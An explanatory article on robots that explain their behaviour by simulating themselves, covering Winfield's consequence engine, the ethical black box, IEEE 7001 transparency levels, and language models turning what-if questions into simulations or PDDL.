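# Self-explanation by simulation: agents that run a model of themselves and narrate what they would do

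## What is self-explanation by simulation?

Self-explanation by simulation is a way for a robot or other artificial agent to answer questions about its own behaviour. The agent has a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which researchers call a simulation-based internal model. When someone asks what it would do in some situation, it runs a copy of itself through that situation in the model and reports what the copy did. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, proposed the procedure in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018). Researchers have since got planning programs, learned controllers and language models to do parts of it.

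Winfield gives the example of an elderly person who lives with a care robot. She should be able to ask it "why did you just do that?", perhaps by pressing a button. She should also be able to ask it what-if questions, which concern situations other than the present one, such as "what would you do if I fell down?"

To explain why it did something, the robot needs a stored record of its actions, which Winfield calls an autobiographical memory. It re-runs the most recent sequence of actions and narrates it. Winfield's sample answer is "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you."

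The robot needs more than a list of its movements to justify the word "because". A log of positions and wheel speeds would show the left turn but not the bump, which happened only in simulation. Before acting, a robot of Winfield's design simulates about thirty possible next actions and checks where each one leads. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, point out that these robots clear their short-term memory after each round of testing, so the prediction is gone by the time anybody asks about it. If a robot remembered the simulated run that led to an action, they argue, it would in effect be recalling its reason for the action. They add that it could also store the runs it tested and rejected, though they think these less useful. That ranking looks doubtful for a user who wants to know about the left turn, because the bump occurs only in the rejected run,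 where the robot carried straight on and hit her.

A record is no help with the what-if question if she has never fallen. Here Winfield's procedure has four steps:

1. Interpret the question. The robot has to get from "if I fell down" to a definite situation, including things she left out, such as which room she is in.
2. Set the internal model to match. In ordinary use the robot's sensors supply the starting point of each simulation. Now the question supplies it.
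3. Run the model. A copy of the robot's controller, the part that turns what it perceives into its next action, acts in the simulated room.
4. Narrate the result. The robot puts the actions it predicts into speech.

Winfield covers all this in a single sentence and gives no sample answer. The robot might say, "I would come over, ask whether you were hurt, and phone your daughter if you didn't reply." If the woman asking is thinking of a fall in the bathroom with the door shut, but the robot sets up its simulation with a fall in the living room, the answer could mislead her even if the robot gets every later step right.

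A run of the model, like a run in the real world, leaves a trace, which is a time-ordered record of states and actions. The narrative is the robot's description of the trace in words. An explanation is faithful when it correctly represents what produces the robot's behaviour. Simulation is an appealing way to achieve this because the code that would respond to a real fall also responds to the simulated one. If a manufacturer instead programmed the robot to say "I would call for help" whenever it heard the word "fell", the user could not tell the difference by listening.

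### What the user does not know

Winfield wanted to address what he describes as an asymmetry in theory of mind. He uses "theory of mind" to mean the ability to explain and predict what oneself and others will do. A care robot will probably have some model of elderly people, and perhaps of the particular woman it looks after. She has no such model of the robot, or has a wrong one, perhaps based on preconceptions about how robots behave. When the robot does something that makes no sense to her, she trusts it less and it becomes less useful to her. On Winfield's account, the robot's answers to her questions would help her build a better model of it.

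For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos of household robots at work and written reports of a robot's day. The participants wrote down 1,893 questions they would want such a robot to answer and rated how important each one was. Questions about how the robot would deal with hypothetical scenarios were among the highest rated on average. Why-questions, the focus of most research in explainable robotics, ranked second from bottom among twelve categories.

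This supports Winfield's second question more than his first, but people asked about hypothetical scenarios less often than they asked what the robot had done and how. Novices tended to ask about simple facts, while people with more experience of robots were more likely to ask how the robot would handle a difficult situation. The user Winfield describes, who has no idea how her robot works, may therefore need prompting to ask what it would do if she fell.

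### Simulation theory and theory theory

The idea of predicting a mind by running one comes from philosophy. According to theory theory, people understand each other by applying general rules about minds. They predict, for example, that a woman who wants tea and believes the kettle is in the kitchen will go to the kitchen. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds instead, typically by making decisions within a "pretend" context (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*). The philosopher Robert Gordon, who helped to introduce simulation theory in 1986, started from the way people predict their own behaviour. As Hoffman (2003) summarises the argument in *A Reading of Robert M. Gordon's Folk Psychology as Simulation*, people are remarkably good at this. They simulate the hypothetical situation, and don't seem to analyse everything that influences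 them. The method works for imaginary situations and the distant future, and people extend it to others. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) stresses that simulation is efficient, because a system that can use itself as a stand-in for similar systems has little reason to build a general theory of them.

A robot that runs a copy of its own controller does roughly what Gordon says people do. Winfield chose simulation theory over its rival because engineers can build it with existing robot simulators, and he claims no principled preference for it. His robots use both approaches. They simulate themselves, but in most of his experiments they predict others with a simple rule that anything moving will keep its speed and direction unless something gets in the way. He expects the care robot's model of its user to consist of rules as well. In an answer about a fall, the robot's predictions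 of its own actions would come from its controller, while its predictions of the user's, such as whether she gets up or replies, would come from somebody's assumptions about elderly people.

The two theories also suggest why the user is at such a disadvantage. She can't easily use herself as a stand-in for a machine that senses and decides so differently, and nobody has taught her the rules it follows. Winfield remarks that people generally understand a partner's beliefs and intentions much better than a cat's. A care robot is presumably even harder to understand than a cat.

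### What Winfield and his colleagues have built

The question-answering robot did not exist in 2018, and Winfield calls that part of his paper a thought experiment. It grew out of his earlier idea of storytelling robots, which *When robots tell each other stories* introduced with the words "If it could be built". The other experiments in the 2018 paper used real robots. One robot moved down a corridor among five others without getting too close to them. Another cut across the path of a robot that stood in for a human heading into danger. These robots used their internal models to choose their next actions, but could not be questioned about their choices.

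Work on explanation continued in RoboTIPS, a project under Marina Jirotka at Oxford. It ran from March 2019 to February 2024, according to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*. The RoboTIPS staff page lists Winfield as having technical oversight of an "ethical black box" and an "explainer system" for social robots. In the abstract of a plenary talk, *Why Did You Just Do That?*, he repeated the question about the fall and described the project's current work to enable social robots to explain themselves.

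The black box, the better documented of the two, is a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The box stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them, though the draft format makes the field for a decision and its reason optional. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft lists answering "Why did you just do that?" among the possible uses, but according to a footnote, a robot that consulted its own box would break the rule that data should flow only from the robot into the box. The box holds only records of what has happened, so it contains nothing about a fall that hasn't happened.

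The project tested the recorder in staged accidents. The first, in 2022, closely resembled Winfield's example. In the scenario, which Winfield described on his blog, a neighbour finds an elderly person collapsed on the floor at home while an assisted-living robot wanders about, apparently having failed to call for help. Volunteers played the people, and a Pepper humanoid followed a behaviour the team had programmed in advance. Two investigators questioned the witnesses and read the robot's logs, and RoboTIPS reports that they correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. Human experts, not the robot, produced this explanation after the event.

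A proposal from the same circle of researchers comes closer to a talking robot. In *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, Kunze, Gunes and colleagues outlined a system that would answer an investigator's questions from the black box's logs, using a language model to word the answers. Their sample dialogue is hypothetical, and all its questions are about the past. They list the faithfulness of the answers as an open challenge because they can't guarantee that the language model will reason properly from the records it receives.

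In Winfield's own published work, a robot that answers what-if questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" by running its internal model appears to have remained a proposal. The project's page of publications and useful links, which runs to 2025, covers recorders, accident investigations, risk assessment and explanations for self-driving cars, but no title on it announces such a robot. A list of titles can't rule out an unpublished prototype, but the abstract of *Towards robots with common sense* (Winfield, 2024) also suggests this. It reports tests on real robots for safety and simple ethical behaviour, and describes robots telling each other stories as current work.

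### The what-if answer in the IEEE standard

The proposal did find its way into a technical standard. Winfield chaired the working group that wrote a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems for the IEEE, the international engineering body, which published it as IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It sets separate requirements for end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, on a scale from 0 to 5. For the end users of a robot, in abbreviated form, the levels are:

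| Level | What the robot's user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, which explains the robot's previous action in speech or on a screen |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function |
| 5 | Not defined |

The what-if answer is thus the most demanding capability the standard defines for users. The levels are not cumulative for this group, so a robot could offer level 4 without level 3. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues said that both functions went beyond the state of the art in robotics, although methods were emerging. The working group deliberately set a high bar to stretch designers, but it did not expect every robot to reach the top level. In a worked example, a fictional company building a vacuum cleaner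 for hospitals stops at level 2 because the machine has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

The standard does not specify how a robot should arrive at its answers. Level 4 requires a what-if function, but the table does not require that function to simulate anything. An assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present, and by that check alone, the robot with the stock sentence about calling for help might pass. The definition of transparency is stricter, because it requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. A stock sentence that did not match what the controller would do could hardly meet that definition. The working group also discussed whether explanations were desirable at all compared with plain logs, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation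 of events and may introduce errors.

That worry has become more practical now that any robot can use a language model to answer almost any question fluently. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that such a model may confabulate unless it can draw on the robot's true capabilities, its decision-making and the traces of what it did. A fall that has never happened has left no traces, so the robot has to produce them with a sufficiently accurate simulation of the room, the user and the robot itself.

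## How does a robot simulate its own behaviour?

Winfield's robots use what he calls a consequence engine, which combines the internal model with a loop that tries possible next actions in the model and evaluates the results. He and his colleagues developed it to make robots safer, but their experiments also give some idea of how well a robot can predict its own behaviour and what can go wrong.

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, trace the idea that an agent could simulate its own behaviour to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. Vaughan and Zuluaga (2006), in *Use Your Illusion*, applied the idea to a mobile robot that rehearsed tasks in simulation, which they thought particularly useful for tasks that could destroy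 the robot. Their robot had no model of many of its own internal processes, but running a controller shows what it does even if nobody has written down how it works. A simulated run can therefore show a user what a robot would do without explaining why.

### One cycle of the engine

Blum and colleagues installed the engine on an e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot whose infrared sensors detect obstacles a few centimetres away. The engine completes a cycle every half second.

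The cycle starts with a tracker, which finds the position and heading of the robot and of anything moving nearby. In the experiments, an overhead motion-capture system did this by following reflective markers on the robots. Tracking would be harder for a robot with only its own camera, and the image processing would compete with the simulation for computing power.

The simulation starts from the tracker's measurements and runs in Stage, an existing robot simulator, which the researchers had loaded with three models. The world model is a virtual copy of the arena. The robot model describes the bodies, sensors and motors of all the robots. The third is a copy of the robot's controller. It runs the same code as the real controller, at the same ten steps per second of simulated time.

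Next, the generate-and-test loop simulates each possible action in turn. In these experiments, an action is a destination, chosen from a grid of points in the arena, plus a reflex that steers the robot away from nearby obstacles. The loop gives the simulated robot one destination and runs the simulation for about ten seconds, with the other simulated robots moving too. This produces a predicted path for every robot.

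An evaluator then checks the paths. It labels an action dangerous if another robot comes within 22 centimetres at any moment. Each action already has a base value, which is highest for destinations near the goal. If the action is dangerous, a further module called the safety logic subtracts a large penalty, typically a hundred times the highest base value on the grid:

- value of a safe action = base value
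- value of a dangerous action = base value − 100 × highest base value

The real controller carries out the action with the highest value until the next cycle produces a new set of values.

The simulator has half a second to test thirty actions for ten simulated seconds each, long enough for an e-puck at top speed to cover one metre. That comes to 300 simulated seconds, so it has to run 600 times faster than real time. The Stage simulator reached about that speed on an ordinary laptop, which communicated with the robot over WiFi.

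Simulating much further ahead would make the robot worse at its task. Almost any action leads to a close encounter eventually, so a robot that counted dangers far in the future would have no safe action left and might never move. Prediction errors also grow with time. Blum and colleagues therefore let the engine adjust how far ahead it simulates, between 7.5 and 15 seconds, and ignore destinations and robots outside an area of attention. As a result, the robot ran only about ten simulations per cycle in practice.

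Winfield described the engine as a "governor" that runs alongside the controller and only inhibits bad actions in a 2014 Robohub post, *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*. Popperian creatures are the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for animals that can discard a bad action before trying it. Winfield points out that the robot can work without the engine. But "governor" understates the engine's influence, because the engine's values determine where the robot goes.

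### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues tested the engine in an arena 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One robot with an engine had to get from one end to the other while five robots without engines, standing in for people looking at their phones, moved around in its way. For comparison, they repeated each trip from the same starting positions with the engine switched off, so the robot headed straight for the far end and relied on its reflex. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation.

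With the engine off, another robot was inside the 22-centimetre safety radius for about 20% of the run on average. With the engine on, this fell to zero, according to Winfield's summary in *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), also on Robohub. Blum and colleagues more cautiously report almost perfect safety in simulation and a large improvement with real robots. With the engine on, the robot took about 50% longer and travelled about 30% further, because it often had to go around the other robots or stop for them.

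In the simulated trials, the engine made its predictions with the same program that then produced the outcomes, so the predictions were bound to be good. Anyone who tested a self-explaining robot only in its own simulator would therefore overestimate how well it predicts its behaviour in the real world.

The corridor also suited the engine because the five other robots ran a simple controller that the researchers had copied into the engine. It could therefore predict how those robots would turn away from walls and each other. The assumption that they would otherwise keep going straight was correct.

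The researchers also measured the engine's errors directly, by recording six real robots for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with the simulated ones. The typical error grew steadily the further ahead the engine predicted. They attribute most of the error to the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were about three degrees out of line with the arena. The errors did little harm in the corridor, because the engine restarted its predictions from fresh measurements every half second. A robot that predicts its response to an imaginary fall gets no fresh measurements, so an early error can affect the rest of the prediction.

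### Two pedestrians and two rescues

Winfield describes a variation in which two robots approach each other and both have engines. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the other run, each turned into the other's path because it had predicted that the other would keep going straight, and they did the dance that people sometimes do on a pavement before getting past. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens.

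Winfield notes that his robots have a much better model of themselves than of others, and suggests that the same is true of people. But a good model of oneself may not be enough to predict one's own behaviour. In the dance, each robot had a copy of its own controller but still mispredicted its path, because the path depended on what the other robot did. A care robot that predicts how it would help someone up after a fall has the same problem. If the person reacts in a way the robot's model of them doesn't allow for, the robot will probably do something other than what it said.

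The rescue experiments revealed a different weakness. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, imagine a robot near a person who is walking towards a hole. The engine rates the danger of each action to both of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
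| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to her, which here is bumping into her. The table contains nearly everything the robot would need to explain itself afterwards by saying, "I bumped into you because you would have fallen into the hole if I had done anything else."

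The researchers tested this with e-pucks and a virtual hole. When a single robot played the person, the equipped robot, or rescuer, intercepted it every time. They then sent two robots towards the hole at once, from equal distances, and gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between them. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one robot about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in 14 runs, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted by Gizmodo. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other.

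The same thing happened with NAO robots, small humanoids. Winfield reports that in three of five trials the rescuer set off towards one robot and then switched to the other. He calls the rescuer "pathologically indecisive". The engine re-evaluated the situation about once a second, and nothing committed the robot to its earlier choice.

Suppose someone had asked this robot beforehand which of the two it would save. If it had run one cycle of its engine and named the winner, it would often have been wrong. A better answer would have been "I'd start towards one of them, but I might switch to the other and end up saving neither." To give that answer, the robot would have to simulate the whole episode, including its own repeated decisions, many times from slightly different starting positions.

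Even a stored run from a real decision can mislead in this way. The winning run in the corridor covers about ten seconds, but the robot commits only to the first half second. If it narrated the whole run as its plan, it would describe about nine and a half seconds of behaviour that it could still abandon.

### Better models of other people

One remedy for the pedestrians' mistake is a better model of the other party. Winfield mentions that a robot could run the whole engine from the other agent's position, as though that agent were another copy of itself. He and a colleague used this approach in experiments where one robot worked out another's goal in order to imitate it. It is less clear that this would help the pedestrians, because if each expected the other to step aside, both might carry straight on.

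Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, use part of this approach. Their robot, Shadow, assumes that a person is heading for one of the objects in front of her. It simulates her walk with a copy of its own path-following controller, but plans her route using only the things she can see. If she would trip over a ball, the robot simulates its own possible moves until it finds one that would make her avoid the ball.

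In 167 valid simulated trials, Shadow judged correctly whether the person was in danger about 80% of the time, and all its mistakes were false alarms. Zapata and colleagues also asked five people to cross a real room while reading, with a backpack in the way. The robot moved to protect them each time. But the researchers assumed throughout that the person would take the dangerous route, so the results are little evidence of whether the robot can predict which route a person will take.

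### The engine inside the engine

The engine simulates what would happen if the robot took a given action, but the user wants to know what the robot would do in a given situation. In their review of robots that explain themselves, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) treat questions about a different action to take now and questions about a different state of affairs as separate levels of difficulty. The user's question is also harder because the robot has to simulate how it chooses, as well as what follows from each choice.

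Winfield and Blackmore say that the simulator contains an exact copy of the robot's controller. In Blum and colleagues' system, this is true of the low-level controller, which drives to a given point and avoids obstacles. The engine, the safety logic and the final selection of an action belong to a separate high-level program on the laptop. To run a simulation, that program sends the number of robots, their starting positions, their controller settings and the length of the run. None of these inputs would give the simulated robot an engine, and each run keeps to one action throughout. So the simulated robot apparently can't foresee a collision and choose a new destination, the ability that distinguishes the real robot from the five others in the corridor.

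This shortcut is sensible for a robot that has half a second to decide, but it leaves out a part of the robot that is important for predicting its own behaviour over a longer period.

*URoboSim* (Neumann, Koralewski and Beetz, 2020) describes a failure caused by this kind of omission. A robot learned where to stand when taking milk from a fridge door by practising in a simplified simulator, which supplied the exact position of every object. It learned to stand in line with the edge of the open door. The real robot failed from there because its control program requires it to see an object again just before grasping it, and the milk was out of view. The simulator had left out this check, so if someone had asked the robot what would happen if it went to get the milk, the simulation would have shown it taking the carton without difficulty.

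Neumann and colleagues built URoboSim, a simulator that runs the real robot's control programs, including its vision software, on realistic images. After 50 practice runs in the simulator, the robot learned to stand facing the milk. Its average retries in simulation fell from about 4.0 to 1.8, and the real robot could then do the task.

The obvious way to complete the simulated e-puck is to give it an engine. But that engine contains a simulated robot as well, and the question arises whether that one should have an engine too. Each level adds a great deal of work. On Blum and colleagues' figures, a ten-second run contains 20 decisions and each decision tests 30 actions, so each extra level multiplies the computing by 20 × 30 = 600. On the same laptop, one decision would take roughly this long:

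| Simulated robot used to test each action | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| No engine | 0.5 seconds |
| An engine that simulates a robot without one | 5 minutes |
| An engine that simulates a robot with an engine of the second kind | 50 hours |

A robot can't spend five minutes deciding how to avoid a collision. Answering a question is much easier because the robot only has to reproduce one sequence of its own decisions. The real robot's simulation engine simulates a robot without such an engine, and an accurate copy does the same, so no deeper level of simulation is needed. To predict ten seconds of its own behaviour, the robot would simulate 20 ordinary decisions at half a second each. The user would therefore wait about as long as the event would last, which is tolerable for a short event. Repeating the prediction with different starting positions would take longer or need more computers.

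The regress returns if the robot uses this better self-model to choose its real actions. That would change how the robot behaves, so the self-model would no longer match it. The designers would then have to add another level or accept an imperfect copy.

To limit computation, Blum and colleagues keep each simulated action fixed and restart the simulation every half second to compensate. Trying every possible switch between 30 actions at 20 decision points would produce 30^20 sequences, or about 3.5 × 10^29, so they suggest sampling possible futures instead. They also designed the simulator to run on several computers at once, although cutting the decision time from five minutes to half a second would take around 600 of them.

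Zapata and colleagues also face a rapidly growing number of possibilities, because their robot considers every combination of person, object and action. They discard moves that the robot couldn't complete before the collision. They also propose ignoring people who are far away, testing the most likely options first, and stopping as soon as an action removes the danger.

A robot's simulation of itself has to include these shortcuts too. If the real robot takes the first safe action it finds but the simulated one searches for the best action, they may choose differently even if they are otherwise identical.

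### Keeping the simulated runs

Wallbridge and Zhang (2022), in *Introducing RISK*, propose recording the simulated runs that Winfield's robots discard, so that people can replay them after an accident. They call this Rapid Internal Simulation of Knowledge (RISK).

In one example, someone is writing at a table with a drink can near her arm. The robot simulates whether she could knock the can over, and acts on the result. If it takes the can away, nothing spills, so a recording of the real events would not show why the robot intervened, but the simulated run would show the can falling. An investigator could also compare the simulated run with what really happened to find out whether the robot's training, its perception or the simulation itself was at fault.

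In 2022 RISK could only show these runs as pictures. Wallbridge and Zhang planned to add spoken explanations and to test whether people without expert knowledge could understand the replays. Most of the system existed only in Gazebo, another robot simulator, so a simulated robot was running the simulations. They concede that this makes the system's validity questionable, especially since they want the robot to run the simulations on board.

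### Learning the model instead of building it

The engine in the corridor depended on people measuring the arena and programming the models beforehand. Few homes come with such a model, and a robot's body can also change. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that learned a simulation of its own body. After it was damaged, the robot learned its new shape and found a new way to walk. A hand-built simulation would have kept simulating the undamaged body. However, the learned simulation did not include the robot's surroundings.

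A learned world model also covers the robot's surroundings. It is usually a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a robot will perceive next if it takes a certain action. The robot's controller can then act inside the network's predictions as it would inside the Stage simulator. The network predicts the next scene, the controller responds, and the network predicts the result.

Blum and colleagues hoped to replace their simulator with learned models, but in 2018 they judged that such models couldn't yet match its detail and precision. Researchers have since trained large networks to predict video, so the gap may well have narrowed.

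Neumann and colleagues raise two objections to learned simulators, and both matter for explanation. The first is that a network trained only on experience may not be reliable in new situations, which are what people are likely to ask about. For example, a robot may never have seen anybody fall. A physics simulator can still apply the laws of motion to a fall, but it needs facts the robot may not have. In Neumann and colleagues' example of pouring pancake mix, the robot typically doesn't know how thick the mix is.

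Their second objection is that information is harder to extract from a neural network's simulation than from a conventional one. A conventional simulator keeps explicit data on where each object is and how it moves, which URoboSim uses to store each episode in a form that lets people ask what the robot did, how and why. A neural network holds the same information implicitly in its weights. If a world model predicted a video of the robot crossing the room to help someone, the robot would need another program to recognise the people and events in the video before it could describe them, and that program could make mistakes.

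A learned world model also doesn't remove the need to simulate the robot's choices. Engineers could train a network on recordings of the robot's past behaviour to predict those choices directly. This would be much faster than running the robot's decision process inside the simulation, but the predictions would be based only on past behaviour. After a software update, the network might still predict what the old version would have done.

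## How does a described situation become a simulation?

When a robot answers a what-if question, it has to set up the starting state of its simulation from a sentence instead of from its sensors. The simulator needs an exact position for every object before it can run, and a phrase like "if I fell down" doesn't give any.

A care robot already has a model that includes a map of the flat, its own location and its battery level, so the description only has to supply what is different. The robot has to make those changes in a copy of the model. If it entered a hypothetical fall into the model it acts on, it might phone for an ambulance whenever somebody asked about falling.

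### Seen and described objects in one format

Mavridis and Roy (2006), in *Grounded Situation Models for Robots*, describe a robot arm that could talk about the objects on a table. Its grounded situation model is a record of the robot, the person and each object, which the robot updates both from its camera and from what people tell it. The record holds every property, such as position, colour or size, in three forms:

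- a probability distribution over exact values, which suits noisy camera measurements
- a single value, which the robot needs in order to reach for the object
- a probability for each word that might apply, such as "left", "right" or "center"

The robot converts exact values into words when its camera detects an object, and converts words into probabilities over exact values when a person describes one. In one demonstration, a user said "there is a blue object at the left" while the camera was pointing elsewhere. The robot set the probability of "left" to 1 and spread it evenly over all the positions that count as left. It could then say that the object was blue. When the user asked how big it was, the robot answered "I have no idea", because nobody had mentioned a size, so all sizes were equally likely. After it turned its camera and saw the object, it answered "small".

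A robot that has to imagine a fall needs to separate what it has heard from what it doesn't know, but this uncertainty can disappear as soon as a simulation starts. Mavridis and Roy recommend simulating physics with a single value instead of a whole distribution, which would take far more computing. Their program uses the mean. For an object somewhere at the left, the mean is the middle of the left side, which is harmless. But if a woman is equally likely to fall in the bedroom or the bathroom, her mean position may be inside the wall between them.

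The arm understood three colours, three sizes and five locations. It passed the first two of the five parts of the Token Test, a children's language test that uses instructions such as "touch the large red circle". It could imagine objects but not events, because it could not simulate what would happen to those objects next.

### From a question to a physics engine

*Answering Visual What-If Questions* (Wagner, Basevi and colleagues, 2018) connected sentences to a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Each scene was a simulated table with five household objects, such as a banana, a screwdriver and a bottle of mustard. Given a sentence like "the robot drops the screw driver on the foam", the system had to describe what would happen to each of the other objects.

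A neural network called the parser first extracts the type of action (push, rotate, drop or remove), the object, and details such as the direction of a push. The physics engine carries out the action and runs for five simulated seconds. Another network then turns the objects' paths into sentences such as "the foam is pushed by the screw driver".

The parser identified the type of action 97.5% of the time, the object 94% of the time, and the direction of a push 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, it parsed about 82% of pushes completely correctly (0.975 × 0.94 × 0.90). It got the direction of rotations right only 68% of the time, but many of the human descriptions of rotations were wrong.

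Wagner and colleagues scored each answer by how well the objects it mentioned matched those in a human description of the outcome, with 1 as a perfect score. The system scored 0.64, compared with 0.53 for a neural network that answered without a physics engine and 0.95 for people. With the true paths of all the objects, the system's score rose only to 0.67, so most of its shortfall came from describing the result rather than understanding the sentence.

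As in the simulated corridor trials, the same program produced both the predictions and the correct outcomes, which made the test easier. The system also received the exact position of every object, so the sentence only had to supply the action. The engine applied a force to the object, with no robot on the table.

Kunze and Beetz (2015), in *Envisioning the qualitative effects of robot manipulation actions using simulation-based projections*, did put a robot in the simulation. They wanted a robot to work out what might happen if it made pancakes in a certain way. Their questions are in Prolog, a logic programming language, and not in English. The procedure has five steps:

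1. A query lists what is in the scene, such as a kitchen, a robot and some pancake mix. It also names a plan and the settings to try, such as several angles for the spatula.
2. The program builds the scene in the Gazebo simulator and fills in default values for any physical properties that nobody has specified.
3. The robot's control program runs in the simulation once for each setting, while monitors log its actions and the objects' positions and contacts.
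4. The program translates each log into a timeline, which lists facts and the intervals during which they were true. One object counts as "on" another, for example, if they are touching and the first is above the second.
5. A further query searches the timelines. To find successful flips, it looks for runs in which the pancake was on the pancake maker both before and after the flip.

The simulated robot flipped the pancake at the three smallest of six spatula angles and failed at the other three. In another experiment it poured the mix in different ways, and Kunze and Beetz used 474 of these runs to train a program that predicts whether a pancake will be small, medium or large. The program was right 92% of the time, but always predicting "small" would have been right 74% of the time, because 350 of the pancakes were small. The program correctly classified only 8 of the 32 medium ones.

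The experiments took place entirely in simulation, which was too slow for a robot to use while cooking. Speed matters less when the robot is only answering a question. As with the milk in the fridge door, the simulator's omissions are a more serious problem. The simulator turns the mix into a pancake after a fixed time, whatever the temperature. If someone asked what would happen with the pancake maker switched off, the timeline would show a cooked pancake.

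### Language models as translators

Wagner and colleagues' parser could handle only four kinds of action. A language model accepts any sentence and can write code for a simulator, but code that runs may still simulate the wrong thing. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them from 2025, on 334 descriptions of physical events to animate. Of the programs written by the best model, DeepSeek-R1, 99.7% ran without crashing, but only 21.5% produced a video that matched the description on every point checked. In mechanics, the area closest to a fall, 27.7% did. An AI judge compared the videos with the descriptions and agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

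Newer systems appear to be much better. In Xiong, Wang and colleagues' *Text2Sim* (2026), several AI agents write a simulation, run it, check the result and correct the code. Across 42 descriptions, AI evaluators gave it an average of 95 out of 100 for physical quality. They gave four rivals, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, an average of about 82. These ratings aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' earlier figures, which count only perfect matches.

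Language models can also furnish whole rooms. The rooms in *SceneSmith* (2026) contain 71 objects on average, and 95.6% of the objects stay stable when the physics simulation runs. But even in a well-built room, the described event may not happen. According to *ESG* (2026), an earlier system called Scene Language produced valid layouts 72% of the time but completed only about 3 of 18 described events. The comparison may be a little unfair to Scene Language because the researchers had to convert its output for their own simulator.

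A care robot needs a model of the actual home it works in, and a video of that home would be a better starting point than a plausible invented flat. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra turns a video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene with joints and collision shapes. If the home were already simulated this way, the user's sentence would only have to add the fall.

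Other researchers have language models write planning models, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A question about a fall mostly changes the starting state.

Early in 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) found that most language models struggled to translate descriptions into fully correct PDDL. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models. They gave each one a description and a domain file, had it write the problem file, and let it correct its work up to twice. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt:

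| Model | Type of problem | Passed automatic checks | Matched the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Simple | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | Simple | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Simple | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | With times or quantities | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | With times or quantities | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With times or quantities | 93% | 25% |

The lowest figures exaggerate the errors. Rosa and colleagues could test whether two files meant the same thing only for the simple problems. For the others, they tested whether the files were identical apart from object names, so some of the mismatches may be acceptable translations. Still, incomplete starting states were among the main errors, and a question about a fall depends most on the starting state. The automatic checks offer little protection. They include a language model that judges whether the file fits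 the description, and when the researchers reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13.

The checks also require that a planning program can find a way to reach the goal. This makes sense for someone who wants a plan, but not for someone who wants to know what would happen. If the user fell behind a locked door, a correct model would contain no way for the robot to reach her, and the checks would reject it as faulty. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) goes further by having an AI agent add missing facts when the planner can't find a solution without them. The agent is told to add only facts that must be true, but it could easily conclude that the door must be open. The prompts in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) seem safer for this purpose because they warn the language model that the information given may not be enough to solve the problem.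 In that case, the model should propose a subgoal or infer what is missing.

A translator should also be able to refuse a goal that it cannot express. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from colleagues, half of which PDDL could not express with the domain and objects provided. Six language models gave the right response 92% to 96% of the time, but each translated between two and four of the 45 impossible goals. These errors were much more common before the researchers added examples to the prompt of why a goal might be impossible.

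In Balyo and colleagues' application, the starting state comes directly from a video game. Rosa and colleagues use descriptions that mostly spell it out, and they leave vaguer language to future work. Even the benchmark in *PDDLCoder* (2026), which withholds the conditions and effects of actions, supplies the starting state. These planning studies therefore don't measure how well a language model fills in a starting state the speaker leaves out.

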